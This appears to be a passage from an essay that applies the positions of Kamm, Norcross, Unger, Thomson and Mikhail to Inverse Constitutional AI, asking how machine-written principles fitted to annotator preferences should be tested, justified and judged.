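Testing a principle on new cases partly addresses the objection that it is ad hoc. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, recommend using series of similar but not identical scenarios to probe how models handle medical, legal and translation ethics. Kamm tests her principles in the same way.

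### Applying the philosophers' positions

The two papers on Inverse Constitutional AI don't cite Kamm or her critics, so the applications below are extrapolations from what these philosophers wrote about human judgments and human theorists.

Norcross's complaint becomes more serious when a machine writes the principles, because finding one that fits means less the more candidates someone tries. Kamm could try only so many distinctions in a career, while a model can produce 400 candidate principles for a single dataset. The model also won't run out of morally respectable ones. In Zhu and Lazar's sample, each model's rubric added about five points per dilemma that the philosopher had left out. But automation also makes it easy to hold back cases for testing.

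Kamm would also want a rationale, the second stage of her standard. In one of Findeis and colleagues' datasets, a principle favouring numbered lists matched the annotators' choices 73 per cent of the time when it applied, and nobody would look for a deep rationale behind it. Asking the model for a rationale wouldn't help much, because it can write a fluent one for almost anything. A better test would be to give a second model only the rationale and see whether it reaches the verdicts that the principle implies. Kamm could also cite the averaged rankings that matched no individual set as a reason to study one judge at a time, though she would still need a judge whose verdicts don't change with the order of the cases.

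On Unger's view, the problem begins with the training verdicts. If annotators respond to irrelevant features, a constitution that reproduces their choices well will also reproduce their biases. He might still find the method useful for exposing those biases. On PRISM, a principle favouring "overly lengthy" responses applied to 97 per cent of pairs and matched the annotators' choices in 58 per cent of them. Findeis and colleagues suggest removing or rebalancing the preferences behind such a principle. Someone would then have to decide which features are irrelevant, a difficulty Unger also faced.

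Thomson was willing to let a simple principle overrule a popular verdict, and she gave reasons for rejecting that particular verdict. A constitution that matches 66 per cent of the annotators' verdicts overrules about a third of them, but the procedure treats every mismatch as an equal loss, and the score does not show whether the principle or the annotator was wrong. To follow Thomson, someone would have to go through the mismatches and give a reason for siding with the principle in each kind of case.

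Mikhail could accept a machine-written principle as a description of people's judgments without treating it as an authority on what is right. But the constitutions so far aren't descriptively adequate in his sense. At most one of the two PRISM lists can state the rules people follow, and their scores don't show which one, if either, does. Researchers could find pairs of responses on which the two lists disagree and collect new human judgments about those pairs. If one list matched those judgments clearly better, it would be the better description, but Kamm would still ask why anyone should follow it.
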